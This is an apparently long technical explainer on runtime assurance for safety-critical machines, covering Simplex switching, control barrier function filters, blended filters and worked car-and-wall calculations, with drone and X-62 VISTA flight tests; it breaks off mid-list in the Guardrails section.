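# Runtime monitors that veto operator commands, and what they guarantee

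## What does it mean for a machine to veto its operator safely?

A runtime monitor is a component that checks a machine's state and commands while the machine runs. Some monitors only raise an alarm. Others can block, alter or replace a dangerous command, even one from a trained operator at the controls. A veto is any intervention that keeps a command from taking effect as given. Fighter jets, airliners, trains and surgical robots carry monitors with this power. On the F-16, for example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

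Engineers can check a simple control law against its requirements, but they have no comparable method for a pilot's judgement, and seldom one for a large neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a way round this problem called runtime assurance (RTA), in which engineers leave the source of the commands unverified and verify a smaller mechanism between that source and the machine.

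### From the operator's hand to the machine

The operator is the person whose commands drive the machine, such as a pilot, a driver, a surgeon or someone at a remote console. Hobbs and colleagues write the operator's command as u_des, the desired input. The monitor uses this command and the machine's current state, x, to compute whether the command would lead to a dangerous state. The state is a list of numbers, such as position and speed, that the sensors supply. The monitor passes a harmless command through unchanged and replaces a dangerous one. The input that reaches the brakes, motors or control surfaces is u_act, the actual input. The machine moves, the sensors measure the new state, and the loop repeats, usually many times a second.

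The replacement often comes from a backup controller, a simple and trusted control law or manoeuvre such as braking at full force. Because it only has to keep the machine safe, engineers can analyse it far more thoroughly than a controller that must also be fast, smooth and efficient. The unverified source of commands, which may be a person or software, is called the primary controller. The monitor aims first to keep the machine within its safety limits, and then to stay as close to the original command as those limits allow.

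Road vehicles illustrate three levels of intervention. A warning leaves the operator's command unchanged. For example, European Union rules on speed assistance in cars allow the accelerator pedal to vibrate when the driver exceeds the speed limit (EUR-Lex, 2023). Soft protection resists the command but lets the operator override it. The same rules allow a car to cut engine power at the limit, provided that the driver can restore it by pressing the pedal harder. Hard protection does not allow an override. *Directive 2002/85/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) requires lorries above 3.5 tonnes to carry a limiter, set so that they cannot exceed 90 kilometres per hour.

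Soft protection is designed to let a driver override the monitor by flooring the pedal, so it cannot guarantee safety for every possible command. A strict guarantee therefore requires either hard protection or the assumption that the operator will not override soft protection.

### The car that has not yet hit the wall

Suppose a car's only safety rule is not to hit a wall. Hobbs and colleagues place the car two feet from the wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. If it is heading for the wall, it has not yet broken the rule, but it cannot avoid a crash because no brakes can stop it in two feet.

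Control engineers separate these two facts by using two sets of states. The constraint set holds every state in which the machine breaks no safety limit at that moment. It is defined by inequalities φᵢ(x) ≥ 0, one for each limit. For two aircraft in formation that must stay 30 metres apart, the only inequality is that their distance minus 30 is at least zero. The safe set is usually smaller. It holds the states from which the machine can still respect the limits for all future time, so it excludes the doomed car even though the car is in the constraint set.

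A monitor has to act at the edge of the safe set, while the backup controller can still prevent impact. If it acted only at the edge of the constraint set, it would act at the moment of impact. For the car, the edge of the safe set depends on speed as well as distance, and a braking calculation gives the highest speed from which the car can stop in the remaining space.

The edge of the safe set also depends on what the machine can do. The set shrinks if the brakes wear or the backup manoeuvre is weaker, even if the wall has not moved. The largest safe set that any permitted control could achieve is called the viability kernel. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey of control methods that learn from data, the computation needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Engineers often use a smaller set that they can compute, so the monitor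 vetoes some commands that would have done no harm.

What makes a safe set useful in a proof is forward invariance, the property that a system which starts in a set never leaves it. For a set S and a starting time t₀, this reads:

x(t₀) ∈ S ⟹ x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀

If S also lies entirely inside the constraint set, the machine never breaks a limit. Forward invariance depends on both the machine and its controller, so whether a set is invariant can't be determined without specifying what controls the machine. A car with a brick on the accelerator will leave the safe set, but the same car may stay inside it indefinitely if a working monitor sits between the pedal and the engine.

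We can check that a machine will always stay within a set without simulating its whole future. A machine that moves continuously can leave a set only through its edge, so it is enough to show that at every point on the edge the motion points inwards or along the edge. With some smoothness conditions, this is Nagumo's theorem, which Hobbs and colleagues give as a way to confirm that a candidate set is invariant.

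### Verification, validation and assurance

Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which establishes whether those requirements were the right ones. Proving that a car never leaves its safe set is verification, while checking that the safe set is the right one is validation. Hobbs and colleagues phrase the two as the questions "Did we build the system right?" and "Did we build the right system?" NASA's guidance for systems engineers ties verification to each "shall" statement in the requirements, and validation to the product's purpose in the environment where people will use it.

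A track test can verify that the lorry limiter holds the lorry to 90 kilometres per hour, but not that 90 is a safe speed. That speed is unsafe on an icy bend, and even a perfectly verified limiter would allow it there.

Assurance is justified confidence that a system does what it should, whether that confidence comes from proof, tests or a service record. The final draft of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international vocabulary standard, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Assurance is always about a claim, so calling an aircraft "assured" means little until someone states the claim and the conditions under which it applies.

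The draft also borrows a distinction from logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. A mathematical proof about a monitor is a valid argument, but it is sound only if its premises about brakes, cameras and processors are true, which engineers have to establish by other means.

### The general form of the guarantee

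Written out in words, the guarantees that engineers seek for such monitors have a common shape:

> For all commands: if the machine starts in the safe set and the listed assumptions hold, then it stays in the safe set.

The conditions under which a monitor can guarantee safety vary by method. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical machines, lists them for one common type of monitor. The starting state must be safe, the description of the machine's motion must be correct, a safe command must be available, and the timing must be consistent. The monitor also needs fresh estimates of the state, with justified bounds on their error. Most of what can go wrong involves a false assumption about the model, the sensors, the timing or the specification.

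The model is the set of equations that predicts how the machine will respond to a command, including how hard it can brake or turn. The safety proof is about these equations, and real machines deviate from them. Hobbs and colleagues write that the guarantee is invalid when the deviation is significant. One remedy is to replace a single prediction with a range. For example, the engineer assumes that the braking force lies between a weak value and a strong one, and proves safety for the whole range. This assumption is easier to satisfy, but it can still fail if, say, an oil spill takes the brakes below the weak value. The safe set also shrinks, because the monitor must allow for the worst case.

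A monitor acts on the state its sensors measure, which may differ from the true state. The regulation on speed assistance in cars, for example, uses the term "perceived" speed limit throughout. The text on EUR-Lex requires the system to determine the limit correctly over at least 90 per cent of the distance driven, when road signs are visible and there is no fog, heavy rain or snow. If a car's camera reads 80 where the sign shows 50, the car will hold the driver to 80 even if its control law has no fault. Designers can add a second monitor that detects a dead or stale signal and stops the first from acting on it. This prevents a veto based on bad data, but it also leaves the machine without protection until the signal returns.

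The proof must also account for time, because a digital monitor checks the machine at separate instants and the machine keeps moving between them. At 100 miles per hour, a car covers almost fifteen feet in a tenth of a second. Hobbs and colleagues concede that testing a predicted path at sampled points does not strictly prove invariance, because the path could leave the set between two samples and come back. They consider the approximation good enough for most practical purposes, and suggest finer sampling or an extra margin where it is not. The response itself can also be delayed. The European speed assistance may start to act as late as 1.5 seconds after the car has passed the limit. That may be tolerable in a driving aid, but the set of permitted speeds is not invariant, since the car leaves the set before returning to it.

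The specification is the written account of what counts as unsafe. Errors in the model, the sensors or the timing may let the machine leave the safe set, but if designers omit a harm from the specification, people can be hurt even if the machine never leaves the safe set. The simplest case is a wall missing from the map. Hobbs and colleagues note that in practice designers can rarely write down the full set of constraints explicitly. Their example is a lift, which must not open its doors while moving or move while its doors are open. These rules concern how parts of a system interact, so a description of only the lift's position and speed would miss them. Verification cannot find such an omission because it checks the system against the same incomplete list, so finding it requires validation.

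### Why the operator seems not to matter

The four assumptions deliberately leave out the operator. The monitor uses the machine's state and the proposed command in its calculation, but not the command's source. "For all commands" therefore includes commands from a calm expert, a panicking novice, an unconscious pilot slumped on the stick or a faulty program. Hobbs and colleagues call the mechanism "entirely agnostic" to the structure of the primary controller, so engineers can replace that controller or make it more complex without repeating the safety proof.

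Recent work with people at the controls relies on the same generality. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), on a monitor for a research version of the F-16, applies one theorem to a source of commands that "may represent a human or AI operator". *Safety with Agency* (2025) presents a monitor for motorsport that changes a human driver's actions as little as possible. The monitor contains no explicit model of the driver's intent, on the grounds that methods that need to know the operator's habits in advance become less reliable across people with different intentions and skill levels.

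A proof for a monitor that overrules software may not carry over unchanged to one that overrules a person. Hobbs and colleagues present runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, but warn that it does not replace having some confidence in the primary controller. That confidence would be unnecessary if a theorem held for all commands and its assumptions were all secure.

The formula represents the operator only as a stream of commands, u_des. A real pilot can also reach for an off switch or fly differently after a veto, and u_des includes neither. It remains to be tested whether the four assumptions hold equally well regardless of which person or machine the monitor overrules.

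## How does switching to a backup controller keep a system safe?

One way to build a monitor that copes with every possible command is to give it only two options: pass the operator's command through or hand the machine to the backup controller. The monitor switches to the backup if the machine might leave its safe region before the next check. Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture, and they certify only the backup controller and the monitor, as Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*.

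Lui Sha and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed Simplex in the 1990s. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi described it in an early report, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). Their *Evolving dependable real-time systems* explains that the original problem was software upgrades. A plant that runs on commercial components has to install new versions from its vendors, some of which have bugs, and Simplex was meant to make it safe to do so on a running system. Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) gives a more general account. Crenshaw's *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), a dissertation written under Sha, describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

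### A sorting program that cannot give a wrong answer

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Bubble sort is slow, but it is simple enough for engineers to prove correct. A faster program is too complicated to verify. To get the speed without the risk, Sha surrounds the fast program with a few simple safeguards:

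- A small verified component lets the fast program move the items in the list, but not change, add or delete any.
- When the fast program finishes, the same component runs through the list once to check that the items are in order.
- A timer limits how long the fast program may take.
- If the result is late or out of order, bubble sort does the job instead.

A list that holds exactly the original items in sorted order is correct, however it was produced. Sha therefore points out that the system is provably correct for any sorting component, "including the use of a human to do the sorting". Even if that person is careless or tries to sabotage the list, the worst that can happen is a delay while the timer runs out and bubble sort sorts the items.

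Course slides from the University of Illinois illustrate the benefit of a backup with a student's grades. A correct and fast sorting program earns an A, a correct but slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F. The student, Joe, has a 50 per cent chance of writing a fast routine correctly, so if he hands in that routine alone, he fails half the time. If he adds a check that switches to bubble sort, which is slow but correct, when the fast routine gets the wrong result, the lowest grade he can get is a B.

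Controlling a machine is harder than sorting a list. A sorting program can discard a bad result and start again, but a machine can't undo a second of acceleration towards a wall. We can also rarely tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha instead has the monitor check only whether the machine would still be in a state that the backup controller can handle after carrying out the command. If not, the monitor rejects the command, and otherwise it allows it. An operator can therefore still be clumsy, wasteful or mistaken, as long as the backup could recover from the result.

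Sha had human operators in mind as well as software. One of his examples is a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify what the patient will do, so the pump as a whole must be certifiably safe whatever the patient does. Another example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Those laws had been in use for over 25 years, so engineers understood them well. Under its normal controller, the 777 should stay within the range of flight that the secondary controller can stabilise.

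### The switching rule and its proof

Hobbs and colleagues give the rule for a machine that a computer checks at regular intervals. Let F(x, u) be the state that the machine reaches at the next check if it is now in state x and carries out command u. Let S be a safe set inside the constraint set, chosen so that the backup controller never takes the machine out of it. At each check, the monitor calculates F(x, u_des), the state to which the operator's command would lead, and then applies this rule:

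> If F(x, u_des) is in S, carry out u_des. Otherwise, carry out the backup command u_b.

The proof that the machine never leaves S is by induction, which means showing that the claim is true at the start and carries over from each check to the next.

1. At the start, the machine is in S by assumption.
2. Suppose that it is in S at some later check. If the monitor passes the operator's command, the next state is F(x, u_des), which the monitor has just found to be in S. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup controller acts, and by the choice of S the next state is again in S.
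3. The machine is therefore in S at every check.

The argument holds regardless of where u_des came from. It also holds if the operator's next command is no better than the last, because the monitor repeats the test every time.

The argument requires the monitor and the backup controller to work. Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the primary controller cannot corrupt the backup or the switching software, the backup runs on time, and the backup functions correctly despite all the faults the engineers have allowed for. Without these properties, a crash in a shared operating system could disable the primary controller and its safeguard together.

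The rule as stated also doesn't ensure that the system stays safe between checks. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) address this with a stricter rule, under which the monitor must switch if the command could lead to an unsafe state before the next check, or to a state at that check from which the backup could not recover. They applied the rule to a neural network that regulates voltage in a microgrid, a local electricity network with its own generators. In a detailed simulation, the voltage stayed within its limits even when an attacker manipulated the neural network.

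### A worked example: the car and the wall

Suppose a car travels towards a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its backup controller brakes at 8 m/s². The stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the deceleration, so the car needs 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe set is every combination of speed v and distance to the wall d for which d ≥ v²/(2b).

The monitor cannot wait until the wall is 25 metres away, because it checks only every 0.1 seconds and the driver may accelerate at 3 m/s² in the meantime. By the next check, the car would have covered 2.015 metres and reached 20.3 m/s, and it would then need 20.3²/16 ≈ 25.76 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore reject full throttle when the wall is closer than about 27.8 metres. If the driver only holds a steady speed, the same rule allows the car to continue to 27 metres. The car is also safe between checks, because the spare distance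 shrinks steadily as it accelerates, so if any is left at the end of the interval, there was some throughout.

Now suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s². It needs 40 metres to stop, but the monitor still assumes 8 m/s² and starts braking 27.8 metres from the wall. The car hits the wall at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 27.8) ≈ 11 m/s, or about 40 km/h. If the driver used the last permitted tenth of a second to accelerate, the car hits at more than 12 m/s.

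The proof correctly shows that a car that can brake at 8 m/s² never reaches the wall, but this car cannot brake that hard in the rain. If the designer had assumed 5 m/s², the monitor would reject full throttle about 43 metres from the wall, which is some 15 metres earlier than necessary on a dry road. The rule does allow a driver who notices the rain to brake sooner.

### Calculating the safe set in advance or simulating it on the way

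The formula d ≥ v²/2b describes an explicit safe set. Engineers derive it beforehand, and the monitor only has to insert the current values. The derivation takes one line of algebra for a car on a straight road, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that finding an explicit safe set may become intractable for machines with many state variables.

With an implicit safe set, the monitor has no formula for the set's boundary, so at each check it simulates allowing the operator's command and then applying the backup manoeuvre. For the car, it simulates a tenth of a second of throttle followed by full braking, and allows the command if the simulated car comes to rest before the wall. A few seconds of simulation are enough to establish safety for all future time, because a car at rest with its brakes on stays where it is.

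Hobbs and colleagues call the set of resting states a backup set, a small region that engineers already know to be safe. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup set might consist of circles that it can fly indefinitely. For a spacecraft, it might be a family of safe orbits. The monitor has to show only that the machine can reach the backup set without breaking a limit on the way. The F-16's collision-avoidance system works this way, simulating its recovery manoeuvre and comparing the path with a map of the terrain.

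Simulation also adapts more easily. If a sensor reports a wet road, the monitor can use a lower braking figure in its next simulation, whereas an explicit set may need recalculating. But the computer has to finish each simulation before the next decision, and small errors in the model grow as the simulation runs further ahead. Engineers can shorten the simulation by using a larger backup set, which the machine reaches sooner, but a larger set takes more effort to find in advance.

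### When to give control back

The rule so far is unlatched, so the operator regains control as soon as a command passes the test. This can make the ride jerky. Suppose the driver in the example keeps the throttle down and the monitor first brakes just inside 27.8 metres. A tenth of a second later, the car is moving at 19.2 m/s, about 25.8 metres from the wall. Another tenth of a second of full throttle is now permissible because it requires only 25.7 metres. The monitor lets the car accelerate, then has to brake again at the next check, so the car goes from hard braking to acceleration and back within 0.3 seconds.

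Engineers call this rapid alternation chatter. The car never leaves the safe set, but according to Hobbs and colleagues, chatter can wear out actuators, interrupt other components and make the intervention unpleasant for passengers. A latched monitor avoids chatter by keeping the backup controller in charge until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time or a particular state of the machine. Some designs wait until a person assesses the problem and returns control manually. Latching does not weaken the proof, because the backup keeps the machine in S for as long as it runs. However, it locks the operator out for longer than safety requires.

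Damare and colleagues' monitor returns control only if the system, at its present rate of change, is likely to stay clear of the edge of the safe set for several more checks. They chose this condition by rule of thumb, since returning control too early would only cause another switch. Another remedy is to correct the command gradually instead of replacing it, and Hobbs and colleagues write that filters of this kind eliminate chatter. But Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, list chatter among the weaknesses of such filters, because small fluctuations near the edge can switch the correction on and off.

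### A backup controller that nobody has verified

Classic Simplex needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe, and for many machines no one knows how to construct one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop this requirement. Their backup controller may be a neural network or an optimisation program, and it may be wrong. The monitor checks each plan that it produces, in the following steps:

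1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan, which is a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one and then tries to bring the machine to safety.
3. The monitor simulates the whole plan. It accepts the plan only if the machine breaks no limit on the way and ends in a condition that is safe forever.
4. If the monitor accepts, the machine carries out the command from the primary controller, and the monitor stores the rest of the plan.
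5. If the plan fails the test, or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

For the car, an accepted plan might be "accelerate for a tenth of a second, then brake to a halt". The car accelerates, and "brake to a halt" stays in memory. If the backup controller then produces nonsense, the car follows the stored plan and brakes.

The safety proof is again by induction, but on the stored plan instead of a set of states. The monitor must start with a plan that is safe forever. At each step after that, it either replaces the plan with another it has checked or carries out one step of the old plan, and the rest of that plan is still safe. The monitor therefore always has a safe plan in memory, whatever the two controllers do.

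A monitor that rejected everything would satisfy this theorem too, so Mehmood and colleagues add a second theorem, on what they call transparency. The primary controller is never overruled if all its commands are recoverable, the backup controller always finds a safe plan where one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Together, the theorems imply that a bad backup controller, which can cause an accident in classic Simplex, causes unnecessary vetoes here instead. A human operator would experience these as the machine interfering for no good reason.

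Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex in simulations where groups of F-16s flew towards each other across a circle, with neural networks for collision avoidance as the backup. The networks came from a system designed for two aircraft. With three, the networks on their own let a pair come within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to a minimum of 1,500 feet, kept the same aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet. In a case with four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft more than 5,000 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them fly much closer to their intended paths.

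The drawback is that the monitor must simulate every plan in time while the machine is operating, and if the model includes uncertainty, it must calculate all the states the machine might reach. For seven simple robots, this took about two milliseconds. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft on a laptop. If the laptop handled fifteen aircraft in turn, it could simulate only about seven seconds ahead for each in the two seconds between decisions, so a real installation would need faster software or hardware. The monitor still needs an accurate model, and on the wet road it would fail in the same way as classic Simplex.

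### Several monitors in one machine

Large machines often have more than one monitor, and two that are safe separately may fail together. Phan and colleagues show this with a small rover that must never run out of power. When the battery is low, the rover's mission planner switches to a backup that sends it to the last charging station. The planner relies on the return trip using no more energy than the trip out. Only the backup navigation controller guarantees this, so navigation has to switch to its backup when the planner does, or the rover may stop short of the station.

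Monitors can also trigger different manoeuvres at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues consider an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace. A modular design deals with the most urgent danger first, and may break the other limit in doing so. An integrated design looks for one manoeuvre that avoids both, but costs more and takes longer to develop. Shield AI, a flight software company, has started to test combinations of monitors in the air. Logan (2025), in *Resilient Shield*, reports a November 2025 flight with monitors for terrain and for other traffic. The aircraft had traffic on its right and terrain to avoid, and escaped with a climbing left turn. The company built the monitors to a published standard for runtime assurance in uncrewed aircraft.

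### From the model to the real machine

Jäger and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex monitor for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path on a pavement. They gave it two backup controllers, one that can recover from a wider range of states and one that drives faster. Calculating the safe region for one controller in advance took about 100 minutes. On the robot, each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, out of the 50 available.

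They then made the primary controller steer the wrong way for three seconds at a time. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the monitor looked one step (0.05 seconds) ahead and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. On the real robot, which has slipping wheels and imperfect sensors, the same rule failed badly. The team had to make the monitor look further ahead:

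| Look-ahead | Largest deviation of the real robot |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

Only the longest look-ahead kept every configuration within the one-metre limit. The team found it by trial rather than from a theorem, and they propose including wheel slip and actuator delay in the advance calculation so that future versions can derive it. As in the wet-road example, the proof was correct but used the wrong equations, and the robot's measured error exceeded ten metres.

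Some fields still have little published evidence from operational systems. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) reports that a neural network steered a small satellite in orbit and kept its sensor pointed away from the Sun, but leaves the performance of the runtime-assurance layer to a later publication.

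An accurate model would not help with a danger that the designers left out of the safe set. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty instructions, such as one to skip a required checkpoint or drive through a restricted zone. A Simplex monitor that checked for collisions and road edges detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The car completed its mission in 44 per cent of the runs, the same as with no monitor. When Tsai and Hariri added the checkpoints, the restricted zones and the remaining fuel to the monitor's conditions, the figure rose to 73 per cent.

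## How can a monitor correct a command instead of replacing it?

A Simplex monitor can only pass a command through or hand the machine to the backup controller. A driver who presses the throttle slightly too hard near a wall therefore gets full braking, when a lighter throttle might have been enough. A safety filter is a monitor that changes an unsafe command only as much as safety requires. It can calculate the safe command nearest to the operator's, or mix the operator's command with the backup's, giving the backup a larger share as the danger grows. In September 2024, a modified F-16 flew with a mixing filter while its pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits.

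### Control barrier functions

A nearest-command filter needs a number, h, that measures how much room the machine has left. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. For a car that approaches a wall, h can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2b)

If the car in the earlier example is travelling at 20 m/s, can brake at 8 m/s², and is 35 metres from the wall, h is 10 metres.

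By Nagumo's theorem, the car stays in the safe set if h is never falling at the moment it reaches zero. A monitor could enforce only that, but it would do nothing until the car was at the very edge and then demand full braking at once. Hobbs and colleagues explain the usual remedy, which is to limit how fast h may fall everywhere in the safe set:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. A car with plenty of room may use it up quickly, a car with little room must use it slowly, and a car at the edge must not lose any more. The function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, in every safe state, at least one command within the machine's physical limits satisfies this inequality.

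The simplest choice is to multiply h by a constant, also written α, as *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) does in a recent statement of the method. The inequality then becomes dh/dt ≥ −αh, and it follows that

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt)

If h starts out positive, the right-hand side is positive forever, so h never reaches zero.

Barrier functions were first used to verify systems on paper. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed a way to use them while a machine runs. Their method, designed with cars in mind, combines the safety condition with performance goals in a single optimisation that a controller can solve in real time.

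### The nearest safe command

For many machines, the rate at which the state changes has the form f(x) + g(x)u. The term f(x) is the motion that happens without any command, and g(x)u is what the command u adds. The filter then solves this problem at every update:

> Choose the permitted command u that makes ‖u − u_des‖² as small as possible, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The first part measures how far the new command is from the operator's. The left-hand side of the condition is dh/dt written out, where ∇h(x) is how h changes with each state variable. If the operator's command already satisfies the condition, it is the nearest safe command, so the filter leaves it unchanged.

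The car has only one command, its acceleration u, and the condition reduces to an upper limit:

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

The table gives the acceleration that the filter allows a driver who is travelling at 20 m/s and asks for full throttle, +3 m/s².

| Distance to the wall | Spare distance h | Result with α = 1 per second | Result with α = 5 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 35 m | +3 m/s² | +3 m/s² |
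| 50 m | 25 m | +2 m/s² | +3 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 | +3 m/s² |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 m/s² | +3 m/s² |
| 30 m | 5 m | −6 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² | −8 m/s² |

With the smaller α, the filter starts reducing the throttle more than 50 metres from the wall and applies the brakes gradually. With the larger α, it doesn't intervene until about 30 metres from the wall, then brakes hard. Both settings keep the car safe. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a common design trade-off between a gradual response that begins well inside the safe set and an abrupt one near its edge.

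Machines with several commands need a rule for which of them to change. If the commands have no upper or lower limits, the answer is a short formula, which van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, give in this form:

u_act = u_des + μ·(∇h·g)ᵀ

The vector (∇h·g)ᵀ gives the direction in which a change of a given size to the command raises dh/dt the most, and μ makes the change just large enough to cover the shortfall. The filter doesn't change any other part of the command. For example, if a drone pilot flies diagonally towards a wall, the filter slows the motion towards the wall but not the motion along it. *Safety with Agency*, the racing-simulator study of human drivers, applies the same principle of least change.

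### Finding a function that works

The nearest-command filter does not need a backup controller if engineers can write down a suitable h. That is easy for the car, because full braking keeps h constant and so always satisfies the inequality. But even for the car, using the distance to the wall as h would fail. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the driver's command, so the filter would have nothing to adjust.

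Physical limits cause a harder problem. A function may look like a CBF until the machine reaches a state where the inequality requires more braking or turning than the machine can deliver. The optimisation then has no solution. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls it "notoriously challenging" to check that this never happens when the limits are tight. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for when the filter finds no solution.

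Engineers can avoid writing down h by simulating a backup manoeuvre, as in an implicit Simplex monitor, and requiring the inequality to hold along the whole simulated path. This guarantees that a safe command exists, because the backup's command is one. However, the filter must also compute how a small change in the present state would alter the whole path. For a machine with n state variables, that means solving n + n² differential equations at every update, or 72 for an aircraft model with eight variables.

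A safe command may also be useless for the task. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a controller that reliably reaches its goal may stop doing so once a filter corrects its commands. The filtered system can settle somewhere else and even return there after a small push. For example, a robot that heads straight for a goal behind a pillar might stop in front of the pillar, because every command towards the goal is unsafe and the nearest safe command is to stand still. The safety proof still holds, because it doesn't cover reaching the goal.

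### Blending the operator's command with a backup

A blended filter avoids the optimisation. It calculates a weight λ between 0 and 1 and mixes two commands, the operator's u_des and the backup controller's u_b:

u_act = (1 − λ)·u_des + λ·u_b

λ = exp(−β·max(0, h))

The constant β sets how quickly the backup's share falls as the machine gets further from danger. Deep inside the safe set, λ is almost zero, so the operator's command passes through nearly unchanged. At the edge, h is zero, so λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

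Suppose that the driver asks for +3 m/s², the backup asks for −8 m/s², and β·h is 1. Then λ = e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, and the car receives

0.632 × 3 + 0.368 × (−8) ≈ −1.0 m/s²

The driver has the throttle fully down, but the car slows gently. Other values of β·h give the following results for the same two commands:

| β·h | λ | Acceleration of the car |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | +2.5 m/s² |
| 2 | 0.14 | +1.5 m/s² |
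| 1 | 0.37 | −1.0 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | −3.7 m/s² |
| 0 | 1 | −8.0 m/s² |

The safety proof looks only at the edge of the safe set:

1. The machine starts inside the safe set, where h is positive or zero.
2. Since h changes continuously, the machine cannot get out without passing through a state where h = 0.
3. In that state λ = 1, so the machine carries out the backup's command and nothing else.
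4. Engineers chose the safe set so that the backup never takes the machine out of it. The machine therefore cannot cross the edge.

The calculation does not depend on the operator's command at the only place where that command could do harm. The formal theorem also requires some smoothness conditions, but it allows the operator's command to jump suddenly, as when a pilot yanks the stick.

Unlike a nearest-command filter, a blended filter can change a command that is already safe, because λ depends only on the state. When the car is 35 metres from the wall and β = 0.1 per metre, β·h is 1. If the driver is already braking at 4 m/s², the nearest-command filter with α = 1 leaves the command alone, but the blended filter increases the braking to about 5.5 m/s², and the driver may feel the machine interfere.

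The backup also needs to move the vehicle away from the edge, not just stop it. If a car stopped exactly at the edge and the backup only held the brakes on, λ would stay at 1 and the driver could not even reverse. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (Singletary, Swann and colleagues, 2022) reports that an earlier version of the filter tended to get stuck near the edge in this way when the model was inaccurate or a disturbance was large. In the improved version, the backup moves the drone a short distance back from the barrier, so the pilot regains some control.

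Singletary and colleagues ran their filter on a drone with a 10-gram microcontroller. They write that the optimising filter with a simulated backup typically needs a desktop-grade processor. Each calculation took about 0.35 milliseconds and ran 400 times a second. They also divided h by the speed towards the barrier, so that the backup takes a larger share at high speed. In one outdoor test, a pilot flew at a virtual wall at 104 km/h and tried to push through it. The drone began to brake 15 metres away and came no closer than 1.7 metres. In another, the pilot sent no commands from a height of 70 metres, as if the radio had failed. The drone fell, reached 60 km/h and stopped 1.8 metres above the ground.

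### The filter on the X-62 VISTA

Singletary and three colleagues then built a version called Guardrails for a fighter jet, the X-62 VISTA (Variable In-Flight Simulation Test Aircraft), a two-seat F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified to test new flight software. An earlier paper, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), had tested a nearest-command filter in a detailed simulation of the VISTA with a neural network as the pilot. The Guardrails flights used a blended filter and a human pilot. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, which presents the results, no one had previously flown a filter based on CBFs on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

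Guardrails works with two commands, the roll rate and the load factor, which is the force the pilot feels in multiples of normal gravity (g). The backup manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, to the left or the right, whichever is shorter. It takes the aircraft away from a forbidden area without carrying it through a floor or a ceiling. In a level turn at bank angle φ and speed V, the load factor is 1/cos φ and the radius is V²/(G·tan φ), where G is the acceleration due to gravity. Van Wijk and colleagues simulate a similar turn at 200 m/s and 45 degrees of bank. At those values, the pilot would feel 1.4 g and the turn would have a radius of about 4.1 kilometres.

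At each update, Guardrails calculates h in the following steps:

1. It simulates the backup turn from the aircraft's present state.
2. At each point of the simulated turn, it calculates the margin to every limit, such as the height above the floor, and keeps the smallest.
3. It checks whether the aircraft completes the turn, after which it counts as safe.
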